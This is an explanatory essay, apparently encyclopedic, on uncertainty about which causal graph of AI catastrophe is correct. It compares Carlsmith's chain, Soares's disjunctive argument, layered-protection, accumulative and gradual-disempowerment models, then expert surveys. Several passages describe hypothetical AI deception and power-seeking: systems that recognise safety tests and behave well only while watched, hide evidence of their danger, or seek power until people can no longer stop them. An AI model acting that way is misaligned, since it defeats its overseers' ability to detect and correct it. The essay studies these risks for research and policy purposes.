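# Uncertainty about which causal graph of AI risk is correct

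## Causal graphs, and what it means to be unsure of their structure

People who estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe disagree about how one would come about as well as how likely it is. A causal graph is the usual way to write down what has to go wrong, what causes what, and where somebody could step in. It is a diagram of variables in which arrows run from cause to effect and no path of arrows leads back to its starting point. Two analysts may draw the same graph and put different probabilities on it, or they may draw different graphs. If their graphs differ, they can disagree about which policies help even when their overall probabilities of catastrophe match.

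"Catastrophe" here loosely means an event on the scale of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over AI. Defining it more precisely is part of the problem.

### A graph with three variables

Take three variables with two values each: whether the leading AI developers are racing one another, whether they put high or low effort into safety, and whether a catastrophe follows. A simple account of how they hang together is a chain:

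racing → safety effort → catastrophe

Racing makes developers cut safety work, and systems that get less of it are more likely to cause a catastrophe. A causal graph of this chain has one arrow from racing to safety work and another from safety work to catastrophe. It has no arrow directly from racing to catastrophe, so anyone who accepts the graph accepts that racing makes catastrophe more likely only by reducing safety work.

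To calculate probabilities from the graph, an analyst adds a table for each variable showing its probabilities given the values of its parents, the variables with arrows pointing into it. A graph with such tables is a Bayesian network. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses Bayesian networks for its attack scenarios, in part to make the modelers' assumptions clear. For the example, suppose the chance of a race is 50%. Suppose also that safety effort is low with probability 80% if there is a race and 20% if there is none, and that the chance of catastrophe is 20% with low safety effort and 5% with high.

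These five numbers settle the probability of every combination of values. For any three variables R, S and C (racing, safety effort, catastrophe), the rules of probability give

P(R, S, C) = P(R) × P(S | R) × P(C | R, S)

where the bar means "given". In the chain, racing carries no further information about catastrophe once safety effort is known, so R drops out of the last factor and leaves P(R) × P(S | R) × P(C | S). The general rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* derives in the same way, is that the joint probability splits into one factor per variable, each conditional only on that variable's parents. The rule holds if the graph satisfies the Markov condition: given its parents, a variable is independent of everything except its own descendants. The saving is small with three variables (five numbers in place of seven) and large with more. Ten yes-or-no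 variables need 1,023 numbers without a graph, and at most 35 if no variable has more than two parents.

On these numbers catastrophe has a probability of 17% in a race, 8% without one, and 12.5% overall.

### Observing a variable and setting it

An analyst who learns that safety effort is high should lower the probability of a race from 50% to 20%, since races usually go with low effort. Suppose instead that a regulator forces safety effort to be high. The probability of a race stays at 50%, because the regulator's order doesn't affect whether developers race. Setting a variable from outside like this is called an intervention, written do(X = x). An intervention removes all the arrows that point into the variable on the graph, as Hitchcock (2018) describes in *Supplement to Causal Models*. In the formula, it deletes that variable's own factor and leaves the others unchanged.

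In the chain, the difference between observing and imposing high safety effort affects only what the analyst believes about racing. The probability of catastrophe is 5% either way. The two probabilities differ if racing also does harm directly, say because developers in a hurry release systems to more users before anyone understands them. The graph then has an arrow from racing to catastrophe. Suppose the chance of catastrophe under high safety effort is 10% with a race and 2% without. When someone *observes* high effort, only a fifth of cases involve a race, so the probability of catastrophe is 3.6%. When a regulator *imposes* high effort, half the cases still involve a race and the probability is 6%, so an analyst who estimated the benefit of safety rules from the observed cases would overestimate it.

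Kaptein (2025), in *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making*, distinguishes E[Y | X = x], the average outcome among cases where X is already x, from E[Y | do(X = x)], the average outcome if X were set to x in every case. Policy depends on the second quantity, and computing it requires a view about which variables cause which.

### Parameters and structure

The structure of a causal graph is the choice of variables, the arrows between them and the way causes combine. Structural uncertainty is uncertainty about which structure is correct. A parameter is a number within a fixed structure, such as the 80% chance that a race pushes safety effort down. *Estimating the Health Effects of Greenhouse Gas Mitigation Strategies* gives an example from air pollution. The structural question is whether harm rises in a straight line with exposure or begins only above a threshold. The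 height of the threshold is a parameter, "conditional on a specific structure", because it has a value only if there is a threshold.

Modelers tend to give more care to a model's parameters than to its structure. *The state of macro-energy systems research* reports this habit among people who model national energy systems, and adds that they often leave structure out of the standard methods for handling uncertainty, such as running a model thousands of times with randomly drawn inputs. In AI risk, structural choices are hard to undo. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, says modelers make these choices before they estimate any parameter, and finds no consensus on which kind of diagram suits which class of AI risk.

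The most basic way structures can differ is in which variables they contain. Suppose an AI system can recognise a safety test and behaves well only while the test lasts. A modeler who takes this possibility seriously adds a variable for the deception between safety effort and catastrophe, and extra testing then reduces the risk by less than it did in the chain. Without that variable, she could adjust the numbers on the chain but couldn't use it to ask what would happen if someone removed the deception.

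Two modelers who use the same variables may still disagree about an arrow, such as the direct one from racing to catastrophe. In a graph without that arrow, racing does not raise the risk of catastrophe if developers obey a safety rule. When the arrow is included, the probability of catastrophe under the same rule is 10% with racing and 2% without it, so there is still a reason to slow the race.

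They may also agree that two variables are linked but disagree about which way the arrow points. Kaptein's example is a job training program whose participants find work more often than other people. The agency should expand the program if training leads to employment, but expansion achieves nothing if people with good prospects are the ones who sign up. The arrow between racing and safety effort could also point either way. Racing may reduce safety work, or a developer that never cared much for safety may release its systems early, and its rivals may speed up in response.

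How causes combine can matter more than any of this. Engineers trace a system failure back to the failures of its parts using diagrams called fault trees, which join causes with AND gates or OR gates. Suppose three safeguards each fail independently with probability 30%. With the same arrows and the same three input probabilities, the probability of a catastrophe is 2.7% if all three must fail (an AND gate) and 65.7% if any single failure is enough (an OR gate).

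Only some models include dates. Suppose researchers have a 90% chance of eventually finding a reliable way to control very capable AI. In an undated model, the chance of lacking that method when it is needed may be just the remaining 10%. A dated model also includes whether the discovery comes before the first deployment of a system that needs it. If half of the 90% falls too late, that chance rises to 55%. Dates also help with feedback. Racing may cause an accident that then reduces racing, and Jackson and colleagues note that a standard Bayesian network cannot represent such loops directly. The modeler has to use separate variables for racing this year, an accident next year and racing the year after.

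Two causal graphs may also model different outcomes, even if both end in "catastrophe". Jackson and colleagues cite California's Senate Bill 53, whose "catastrophic risk" thresholds cover events with more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. A criminal group with a capable chatbot might cause such an event. Human extinction would probably happen differently, through variables that a graph of the smaller event doesn't need.

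### Different graphs that fit the same data

Even unlimited data often cannot settle which graph is right. In the three-variable example, we can turn the first arrow around, so that safety effort causes both racing and catastrophe, without changing any of the joint probabilities. In this new graph, called a fork, safety effort is low with probability 50%, and a race has a probability of 80% when effort is low and 20% when it is high. A race with low safety effort and a catastrophe, for instance, has a probability of 8% in both the chain and the fork. Turning both arrows around gives a reversed chain, which can reproduce the same figures. The three graphs give different probabilities only when somebody intervenes.

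| Graph | Chance of catastrophe when an observer sees no race | When a regulator stops the race | When a regulator imposes high safety effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: racing → safety effort → catastrophe | 8% | 8% | 5% |
| Fork: racing ← safety effort → catastrophe | 8% | 12.5% | 5% |
| Reversed chain: racing ← safety effort ← catastrophe | 8% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Graphs like these are observationally equivalent, meaning they fit the same passive data equally well but can predict different results of an intervention. A treaty that ended the race would cut the risk by about a third if the chain is correct, but would have no effect on it if the fork is correct.

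*Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) gives an example with variables that can take any numerical value. X is random noise, Y equals b times X plus noise, and W equals c times Y plus noise, so raising X by one unit raises W by b × c. If all the noise follows a bell curve, the fork (X ← Y → W) and the reversed chain (W → Y → X) fit the data just as well, but in both, X has no effect on W.

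Data can in principle identify some causal structures. If racing and government regulation were separate causes of safety effort, they would be independent overall but dependent among cases with the same level of effort. No other graph on those three variables produces that pattern. Ni shows that the direction of the arrows can also be recovered under extra assumptions, such as that the noise does not follow a bell curve or that it has the same variance in every variable. These results apply to numerical variables, though, and many variables in AI risk models are yes-or-no. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that for categorical variables, without assumptions about how causes act on effects, observational data can never narrow the options further than a set of equivalent graphs.

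The order of events in time is more useful. Only one graph fits the probabilities if variables can be caused only by earlier ones, no common cause is missing from the list, every combination of values is possible, and the graph has no unnecessary arrows. Timing rules out the reversed chain here, since a catastrophe comes last. It does not distinguish the chain from the fork, because racing and safety effort develop over the same years and either could plausibly come first. A randomized experiment would distinguish them, but nobody can randomly assign some worlds to have a race and others not to. All of this also assumes a long record of cases. No such record exists for AI catastrophe, as Jackson and colleagues point out, so the arrows rest mostly on arguments about mechanisms.

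There are also too many possible graphs to work through one at a time. Three variables form three pairs, and each pair can have no arrow, an arrow one way or an arrow the other way. That makes 27 drawings, or 25 after excluding the two that form loops. *Counting acyclic and strong digraphs by descents* (2019) gives 543 graphs for four variables and 29,281 for five, and *Number of acyclic digraphs (or DAGs) with n labeled nodes*, an entry in OEIS, an online catalogue of number sequences, gives 3,781,503 for six. Grouping equivalent graphs together doesn't reduce the number by much. *Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models* (2013) counted the groups for up to ten variables and found that the ratio of groups to graphs appears to level off at about 0.267. Even a perfect passive record would therefore leave nearly four possible graphs on average. In practice, analysts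 compare a handful of graphs that someone has drawn because they seemed plausible.

### Is structure only another parameter?

A statistician may well object that the distinction between structure and parameters is only a matter of notation. If we draw one large graph with every arrow that anyone has proposed, a missing arrow is just an arrow of strength zero. In the example, the direct effect of racing under high safety effort was the gap between 10% and 2%, and the chain is the special case where that gap (and the matching one under low effort) is zero. Doubt about whether the arrow exists then becomes doubt about the size of a number, which probability theory can already handle.

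*Confronting the Challenge of Modeling Cloud and Precipitation Microphysics* supports the objection, recommending this strategy for weather and climate models under the name of model expansion. The modeler builds a single model rich enough to contain the rival structures and uses the data to determine how much of that richness is needed. A polynomial with enough terms can approximate any smooth relationship over a limited range, so a modeler need not pick the shape of the curve in advance. The larger model can also represent both AND and OR gates. With three causes, the probability table for catastrophe has eight rows. An AND gate sets the probability to 1 only in the row where all three causes are present, while an OR gate sets it to 1 in every row except the one where all three are absent.

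Uncertainty about an arrow's direction is slightly harder to represent, since arrows both ways between racing and safety effort would form a loop. The modeler can date the variables, or keep both graphs and add an index that records which is correct. *Decision-making under model misspecification*, which applies decision theory to climate policy, uses such an index in the general case, where a parameter picks out one model from a family of rivals. *This Is What We Don't Know*, on Bayesian networks in risk assessment, holds that structural uncertainty cannot be represented in a single network and that assessors must build separate ones. That is too strong for uncertainty about whether an arrow is missing, which a bigger network can represent if everyone means the same thing by every variable.

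Even then, the new parameter is unusual. An analyst who spreads her belief smoothly over all possible strengths gives no probability to a strength of exactly zero, so she has to set some aside for it. More data usually narrows the uncertainty about an ordinary parameter, but when the parameter is the index that separates the chain from the fork, no amount of passive data will change the odds she started with.

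The objection fails when the experts use different variables. A strength of zero describes the relation between two variables, so it depends on how each expert defines them. Suppose one expert measures safety effort in researcher-hours and another records it only as high or low. Within the "high" group, developers in a race probably sit near the bottom. Racing therefore still predicts catastrophe after the second expert accounts for safety effort, so she draws a direct arrow from racing to catastrophe. The first expert's finer measure already captures this difference, so she needs no such arrow. They seem to disagree about one number, but each may be right about her own variables. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists coarse variables like these among the cases where the Markov condition typically fails.

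Overlapping variables cause similar trouble. One expert's "capability" might cover coding and planning, and another's "autonomy" planning and persistence. The two scores will rise and fall together because both include planning, and a modeler who combines them in one large graph will be tempted to draw an arrow between them even though neither causes the other. Experts can also define the outcome differently. If one means an event with 50 deaths and another means extinction, changing the arrows won't reconcile them. The modeler could give each definition its own variable, but she would then need each expert to provide probabilities for things that the expert had left out or thought badly defined. *This Is What We Don't Know* treats the definition of a variable, including the cutoffs that divide a continuous quantity into categories, as part of the structure. Its advice to build separate networks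 is sound for experts who differ on definitions.

Even experts who agree on every definition can be unsure whether any of their graphs is adequate. *Decision-making under model misspecification* separates this uncertainty from uncertainty within a model and uncertainty across models. An index over the known graphs covers only the other two kinds, because a larger graph can include only causes that somebody has already thought of.

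## The rival causal structures proposed for AI catastrophe

Proposed causes of AI catastrophe appear mostly in essays and scenarios. Jackson and colleagues find that writers on catastrophic AI risk usually express uncertainty by telling several stories, and seldom by building an explicit probabilistic model. Comparing the proposals as causal graphs therefore requires inferring the variables and arrows from the prose. Five are worth comparing this way because they differ on whether a catastrophe requires a long run of failures or just one, and on whether it involves an AI takeover at all.

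### A chain in which every step must happen

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, breaks one version of the risk into six steps that would all happen by 2070, and gives each step a probability assuming all the earlier ones have happened. The AI systems he has in mind beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would let them do.

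| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would seek power in unintended ways, but still look attractive to deploy, are much easier to build than ones that wouldn't | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
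| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning it drastically reduces how good humanity's future could realistically be | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. Fairly small changes to the inputs can produce that increase. Raising the two 65% figures to 75%, the 80% to 92% and the two 40% figures to 46% gives 10.4%. When he tried low and high values for every step, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

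The argument's causal graph has an arrow from each step to every later one. Six yes-or-no variables joined in this way need 63 probabilities, but Carlsmith supplies only six. These are enough because he combines the steps with an AND gate and counts any case where a step fails as safe, although he knows that some are not. A developer might build a system with all three properties out of curiosity, without a strong incentive, or a system with only some of the properties might seek power. He would add a percentage point or two for cases like these. Because he leaves them out, along with catastrophes in which AI puts too much power in the hands of the wrong people, his 5% is a lower bound.

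Carlsmith also describes causes that operate within the steps. He expects less responsible developers to deploy risky systems early and others to feel pressure to follow. He also expects smaller accidents to come before large ones and to lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps treaties. These corrections could fail if AI improves too quickly, if safe methods cost much more than risky ones, or if a system behaves well until people can no longer stop it. On this graph, a policy that halves the probability of any one step halves the risk, provided it doesn't change the probabilities of the other steps.

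Many people distrust estimates made by multiplying the probabilities of successive steps. People are reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so a longer list of steps tends to produce a lower answer. Somebody who never goes above 90% gets at most 53% from six steps and 35% from ten. It's also hard to imagine that the early steps have really happened, and estimators who fail to do so will set the later probabilities too low. One reader of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected that a 5% risk means 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which the reader found far too confident.

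Carlsmith grants that these biases are possible but replies that a single overall guess can hide how many things have to happen. As a check, he restated the argument in three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He considers this weak evidence because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six steps. The check shows that his estimates are consistent with each other, but they could all be too low.

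### Catastrophe as the default

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reverses this argument in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (So8res, 2022). He argues that many things have to go right for humanity to be safe from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. He puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%, counting only misaligned AI and leaving out misuse.

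Some of the list concerns the wider world. There has to be a way to use an early, well-behaved AGI to stop anyone else from building a lethal one, and a leading developer has to know of it and accept it. That developer also needs time, so its rivals must either be unable to build AGI for several years or all hold back. Governments must not get in the way. Researchers have to foresee every lethal technical problem early enough to solve it, and do much of the work before they have an AGI to study. The developer's managers have to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and its staff have to notice warning signs and keep the technology from leaking.

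If survival requires everything on the list, any one failure is enough for catastrophe, so the failures combine through an OR gate. Suppose six steps each have an independent 80% chance of happening. A catastrophe that requires all six has a probability of 0.8⁶, or 26%. If survival requires all six, the probability of catastrophe is 74%.

Restating a chain in positive terms does not produce this reversal. Carlsmith's appendix includes a positive version, in which humanity avoids catastrophe if the dangerous systems prove infeasible, if the incentives turn out to be weak, or if any of the other four steps fails. It gives about a 95% chance of safety, matching the original. In both versions one lucky break is enough to save humanity, whereas Soares thinks one piece of bad luck is enough to destroy it. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* raises a similar worry about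 the chain. It argues that the chain encourages people to ask how humanity might avoid a catastrophe instead of how it could reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely, and that this may bias their estimates of the risk downward.

Well before either argument appeared, modelers were unsure which gate to use. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) presents a fault tree that includes four measures for making an AI's goals safe. Its designers did not know whether the AI would need all four, so they labelled the gates "AND/OR?" and listed the question as a research priority.

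For AI catastrophe as a whole, the choice of gate depends largely on what people do after something goes wrong. Carlsmith expects developers and governments to learn something from failures, and cites the nuclear accidents that led countries such as the United States to build fewer reactors. He adds that nuclear weapons have spread less than he would have predicted in 1950, and that people have held back from human cloning and some kinds of genetic engineering, mainly for ethical reasons. Soares calls it wishful thinking to hope that a warning will wake people up. He cites the COVID pandemic, when the US government banned private testing and confiscated protective equipment that states had bought. A deceptive AI might also deliberately hide the evidence of its danger, which none of these other hazards could do.

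Soares anticipates the objection that his steps are not independent. A civilization that can solve one of these problems can probably solve the others, so its chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances. He agrees, and says the common cause is general human competence. If there is a 10% chance that humanity becomes competent enough to do everything on a list of six, and each item otherwise has a 50% chance, then each item succeeds 55% of the time. Treating the items as independent gives a 2.8% chance of survival, but the correct figure is 11.4%. Adding six more items lowers it only slightly, because it cannot fall below 10%. He also concedes that an excellent technical solution might make some of the other items unnecessary, so the AND gate for survival is only approximate. His estimate of the chance of catastrophe stays above 90% because he thinks humanity is unlikely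 to become that competent.

The more damaging objection, raised by a commenter called titotal, is that the post treats the victory of an early rogue AGI as nearly certain without listing it as a premise. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, replied that human intelligence is poor compared with what is possible, and cited AlphaGo Zero, which needed about 72 hours of self-play to surpass some 2,500 years of human thought about Go. He admitted that this doesn't prove the same for science that depends on physical data. Go also has fixed rules that a computer can simulate perfectly. His reply supports a high probability for the missing step, but the step still belongs in the graph. If it had a probability of 60%, the 74% in the six-step example would fall to 44%.

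### Layers of protection that must all fail

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) describes four main ways humanity could survive the next few thousand years. In a technical plateau, the science proves too hard for anyone to build extremely powerful AI. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. Under alignment, powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy humanity. Under oversight, people reliably detect and disable the systems that do have destructive goals. The paper compares these to slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident gets through only if every slice has a hole in its path. The bad outcomes it considers include extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices.

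Writing T, C, A and O for the failure of each layer in that order, the probability of the bad outcome is

P(T) × P(C | T) × P(A | T, C) × P(O | T, C, A)

If each of the four factors is 50%, their product is 6.25%. At 90% each it is 66%, and at 10% each it is one in ten thousand. This is another AND gate. Its layers are roughly the denials of Carlsmith's steps, plus a research ban as a separate way to avoid catastrophe.

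The 6.25% figure is easy to misuse because it doesn't follow merely from each layer having a 50% chance of failing. If the layers are independent, all four fail 6.25% of the time, but if they always fail together, all four fail 50% of the time. A common cause can produce any figure in between. For example, suppose AI progress is fast in half of all possible futures and slow in the other half, and each layer independently fails 80% of the time when progress is fast and 20% when it is slow. Each layer still fails half the time overall, but all four fail in 20.6% of cases.

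Cappelen and colleagues argue that the challenges facing each layer are structurally independent of those facing the others. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, replies that the layers are linked, because the best tool for overseeing powerful AI will probably be other AI, which works only if that AI is aligned. He gives oversight a 50% chance of success and assumes that half of this comes from methods that use aligned AI. If alignment fails, those methods are unavailable, so oversight fails 75% of the time and the overall risk rises from 6.25% to 9.375%. This is an increase of half, though he describes it as roughly a third. A successful research ban would also be a crude form of oversight, and counting it as a third, equally likely method brings the risk to 10.4%.

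As Grossi acknowledges, the formula still holds, because each factor is already conditional on the failure of the earlier layers. Cappelen and colleagues could answer that 50% was their figure for oversight given that alignment has already failed. Grossi's argument works against anyone who enters 50% for lack of a better estimate, but his own results rely on the same kind of default. If he had listed four equally likely methods of oversight, with only one using aligned AI, he would have got 7.8%.

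His other point is harder to answer, because it adds an arrow from *attempting* a ban to the layers behind it. A ban that cut off research funding and then failed would leave people with outdated methods for controlling whatever AI emerged. Grossi suggests that something similar happened with nuclear power, where research slowed after the accidents and operators kept using older, less safe reactors. Suppose alignment and oversight would both fail 25% of the time if nobody tried a ban, but 60% of the time after a failed one. An attempt with an even chance of success would then raise the risk from 25% to 30%. The four-layer graph can't represent this effect because it has no variable for the attempt.

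The list of layers may also be too short. Leonard Dung argued that humanity might survive because aligned AI systems keep misaligned ones in check, with people playing little part. In their published responses to critics, Cappelen and colleagues readily accept this as a fifth layer. They also accept that their method gives an upper bound on the risk, whereas Carlsmith's gives a lower one. But they doubt that they have overestimated by much, and compare the problem to predicting whether a friend will miss a party, where few reasons are left once you've listed illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter. However, people have long experience of why guests miss parties and none of civilizations surviving powerful AI. A fifth layer with an even chance of holding would halve the 6.25%.

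### Slow accumulation without a takeover

Carlsmith and Soares both describe AI systems that overpower humanity. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls the usual picture of a sudden, large-scale event "decisive" and adds an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative picture, AI causes many smaller harms that weaken society's ability to absorb shocks, until a triggering event causes a collapse from which society can't recover.

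Her graph starts with familiar social problems such as false information, manipulation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and job losses. Arrows run from these to the resilience of democratic institutions, markets and social trust. Low resilience and a triggering event together cause the collapse. The trigger can be modest and need not involve AI. Failures also spread from one institution to another and feed back on the first, so the variables have to be indexed by time.

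Kasirzadeh gives no probability for this, but invented numbers can illustrate it. Suppose society suffers one serious shock a year, and each has a 0.1% chance of causing collapse while institutions are healthy. The risk over 30 years is then about 3%. If institutions erode and the chance rises to 2% per shock, the 30-year risk is about 45%. Preventing a single shock would hardly change that figure, because the other 29 would still occur. Restoring the institutions would reverse most of the increase.

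The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, reserves the word "catastrophe" for a single decisive event, so he would not count a slow decline, however it ended. This disagreement is about the outcome variable, and people can settle it by agreeing on a definition. Cappelen and colleagues object more substantially that accumulation does not compete with their model. AI systems might gather power slowly and then destroy humanity all at once. If fairly weak systems caused extinction over hundreds of years, that would count under the model's definitions as a failure of the technical plateau, because the systems would have turned out to be powerful enough to cause it.

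This lets the four layers cover the slow route when calculating a total. It doesn't help with policy, because resilience is not a variable, so nobody can use the model to work out what restoring it would achieve. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh raised a similar practical difficulty, which is that if the danger builds up gradually, no single year of AI development looks risky enough to stop. Cappelen and colleagues agree that this is a political problem, but say that in principle a careful decision-maker would notice that each year of development makes the next harder to prevent, and would act once the total passed some limit.

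The weakest part of the accumulative account is the claim that the collapse is permanent. Societies have often recovered from wars, plagues and financial crises. Kasirzadeh attributes the permanence to the interdependence of modern systems, which could spread a failure everywhere at once and leave nothing intact to rebuild from. This is plausible, but the size of the risk then depends on how tightly the systems are coupled, which nobody has measured.

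*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a slow route to catastrophe that doesn't require a collapse. Economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well, in part because they depended on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, they depend on people less and face less pressure to look after human interests. Competition pushes each company or state to replace people whether or not it wants to. Losses in one area worsen losses in the others. When AI earns most of the income, for instance, its owners can pay for political influence, and the resulting laws may speed up the replacement. All this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its operator asked.

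One objection is that people would still have votes and property, and could use both to stop the process. The reply is that these rights are only as strong as the institutions that enforce them. States that rely on oil revenue, and so need little from taxpayers, offer a partial precedent, though some, such as Norway, treat their citizens very well. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, so much may depend on how strong a country's institutions are when AI begins to replace its workers.

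### Slow diffusion and human control

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, also expect AI to change the world gradually, but they are much more optimistic about the result. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the products companies build with those methods, and the adoption of those products, which happens only as fast as organizations change their habits and rules. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. People also have many ways to control a system in use, such as limiting its access, monitoring it and shutting it down. On this view, alignment is one of several safeguards.

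The graph runs from capability through adoption to harm, with human control as a second cause of the outcome. Large-scale harm occurs only if adoption outruns the safeguards and human control also fails. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of becoming capable enough to be dangerous, adoption then outruns the safeguards 20% of the time, and human control fails in a quarter of those cases. The probability of catastrophe is then 4%.

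These numbers are invented. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasts of this kind are often guesses that gain undeserved authority from being expressed as numbers. They write that if they predicted an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, readers would ask for the evidence. But this criticism applies more to a graph's probabilities than to its structure, so someone who rejects every number in this section can still ask whether adoption is a step between capability and harm.

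A dangerous system might cause harm without being widely adopted. A developer can use its most capable system internally, perhaps to speed up its own AI research, long before any hospital or bank has changed its procedures. This adds an arrow from capability directly to harm. If internal use is dangerous from the start, the 20% factor drops out of the calculation and the risk rises from 4% to 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that capability is different from power, because a system can do only what people give it the access to do. This reply works as long as the access controls hold against the system they restrict, so much of the dispute depends on the probability that control fails. Carlsmith worries that people may not notice the failure in time, because a misaligned system could have reason to behave well for years after deployment.

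### Which structures conflict, and which can share a graph

| | Six-step chain | Ruin by default | Four layers | Slow accumulation | Slow diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether extremely capable AI arrives | yes | taken for granted | yes | not required | yes |
| Alignment of AI goals | yes | yes | yes | no | one safeguard among several |
| A ban on research | as one form of correction | no | yes | no | no |
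| Human correction or control after deployment | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| General human competence | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Speed of adoption | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Resilience of institutions | no | no | no | yes | only in the policy advice |
| Institutions' dependence on people | no | no | no | yes | no |
| How causes combine | every step must happen | one failure is enough | every layer must fail | damage builds up over time | both buffers must fail |
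| Estimate | about 5% by 2070, later above 10% | above 90% within our lifetimes | 6.25% if each layer has even odds | none | none |

The six-step chain and ruin by default contradict each other. Both describe a takeover by misaligned AI, so a modeler can't include them as separate routes to catastrophe. The chain is closer to the truth if a serious failure usually leaves time for correction, and Soares is closer if it usually doesn't. Ruin by default also conflicts with slow diffusion on this point, because Narayanan and Kapoor think that people can keep control of systems already in use.

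Ruin by default and the four layers conflict only in part. Most of the items Soares lists are requirements for alignment to succeed, so they fit inside the alignment layer. If that layer fails 74% of the time, as in the six-step example, and each of the other three fails half the time, the overall risk is 9.2%. Soares would object to the even odds for the other three. The dispute is over whether humanity has any protection left once alignment fails, and whether a ban or a technical barrier could make alignment unnecessary.

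The chain and the four layers fit together easily once their outcomes and time limits match. The chain covers permanent disempowerment by 2070, while the four layers cover several kinds of ruin over thousands of years.

A causal graph can include slow accumulation and a takeover as parallel pathways to the same outcome. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) describe parallel pathways to events that kill all or almost all humans. They classify these events by whether the deaths were intended and, if so, whether a state, another institution, an individual or the AI itself intended them. This gives five pathways, including unintended deaths, and humanity has to block all of them. If the five pathways were independent and each had a 3% probability, the total risk would be 14%, so an expert who has studied only one of them could be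 right about it and still greatly underestimate the total.

Parallel pathways can also affect each other. Eroded institutions would be worse at correcting a misaligned AI, so the graph needs an arrow from resilience to the fifth step of the chain. Carlsmith also describes the reverse influence, in which a power-seeking AI might deliberately weaken those institutions. A modeler who omitted both arrows and multiplied as if the pathways were independent would get the total wrong.

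*Gradual Disempowerment* and *AI as Normal Technology* are harder to reconcile, even though adoption is central to both. Narayanan and Kapoor think slow adoption gives people time to build up control. Kulveit and colleagues think people lose control through adoption itself, even if it is orderly and causes no accidents. Both views could fit a graph in which adoption has arrows to accidents and to society's dependence on people, but Narayanan and Kapoor would then disagree with Kulveit and colleagues about how strong each arrow is.

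An analyst who puts several pathways in one graph, as the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project attempted, still has to decide which effect is larger when a policy reduces one risk and increases another. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) gives the example of restricting access to the most advanced AI models, which may keep them from people who would misuse them but also concentrates power in the hands of those who still have access.

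## How experts divide over structure, and how much it changes the estimates

Most surveys of AI experts ask only for the probability of a catastrophe, and the answers vary widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers from 1,321 AI researchers ran from 0% to 70%, with a median of 5%. These probabilities don't reveal the causal graphs behind them, so finding out whether experts disagree about structure requires asking them how a catastrophe would happen.

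### Surveys that ask about pathways

In August 2020, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* asked 135 researchers at organizations working on AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, then give the probability of each of five scenarios and of anything else. Of these, 75 replied. In one scenario, a single AI system hostile to humanity quickly becomes able to dominate the world. In another, developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence, and people lose control of them. In a third, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about, and people permanently lose some of their influence as a result. The other two were deliberate misuse and a war that AI makes worse.

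Few of the researchers were as undecided as the group's median answers suggest. Those medians were between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios, and 20% for "other". Yet every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, and 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three of the options. The average distance between respondents' answers and the mean was 9 to 18 percentage points, depending on the scenario. If the respondents had split evenly into six camps, each certain of a different option, that distance would have been about 28 points, so the actual distances were roughly a third to two-thirds as large. Respondents were this divided even though their median confidence in their own answers was only 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

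Part of the spread may come from the survey's wording. It counted any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. One reader pointed out that this includes a nuclear war that a well-behaved AI would have prevented had someone built it in time. The researchers had meant to include such cases but agreed that they should have said so. The scenarios also partly overlapped. Opinion was already shifting in 2020, when 69% of respondents said they had lowered their probability for the scenario of a single hostile system since entering the field.

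A more recent study covers a wider group of experts and uses a lower threshold for catastrophe, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks over the next five years. The experts answered in three rounds and could revise their ratings after reading one another's reasons. When each expert picked the three risks that worried them most, 26.8% chose AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, more than chose any other risk. Four other risks were each chosen by between 21% and 24%. If the experts had picked at random, an average of 12.5% would have chosen each risk.

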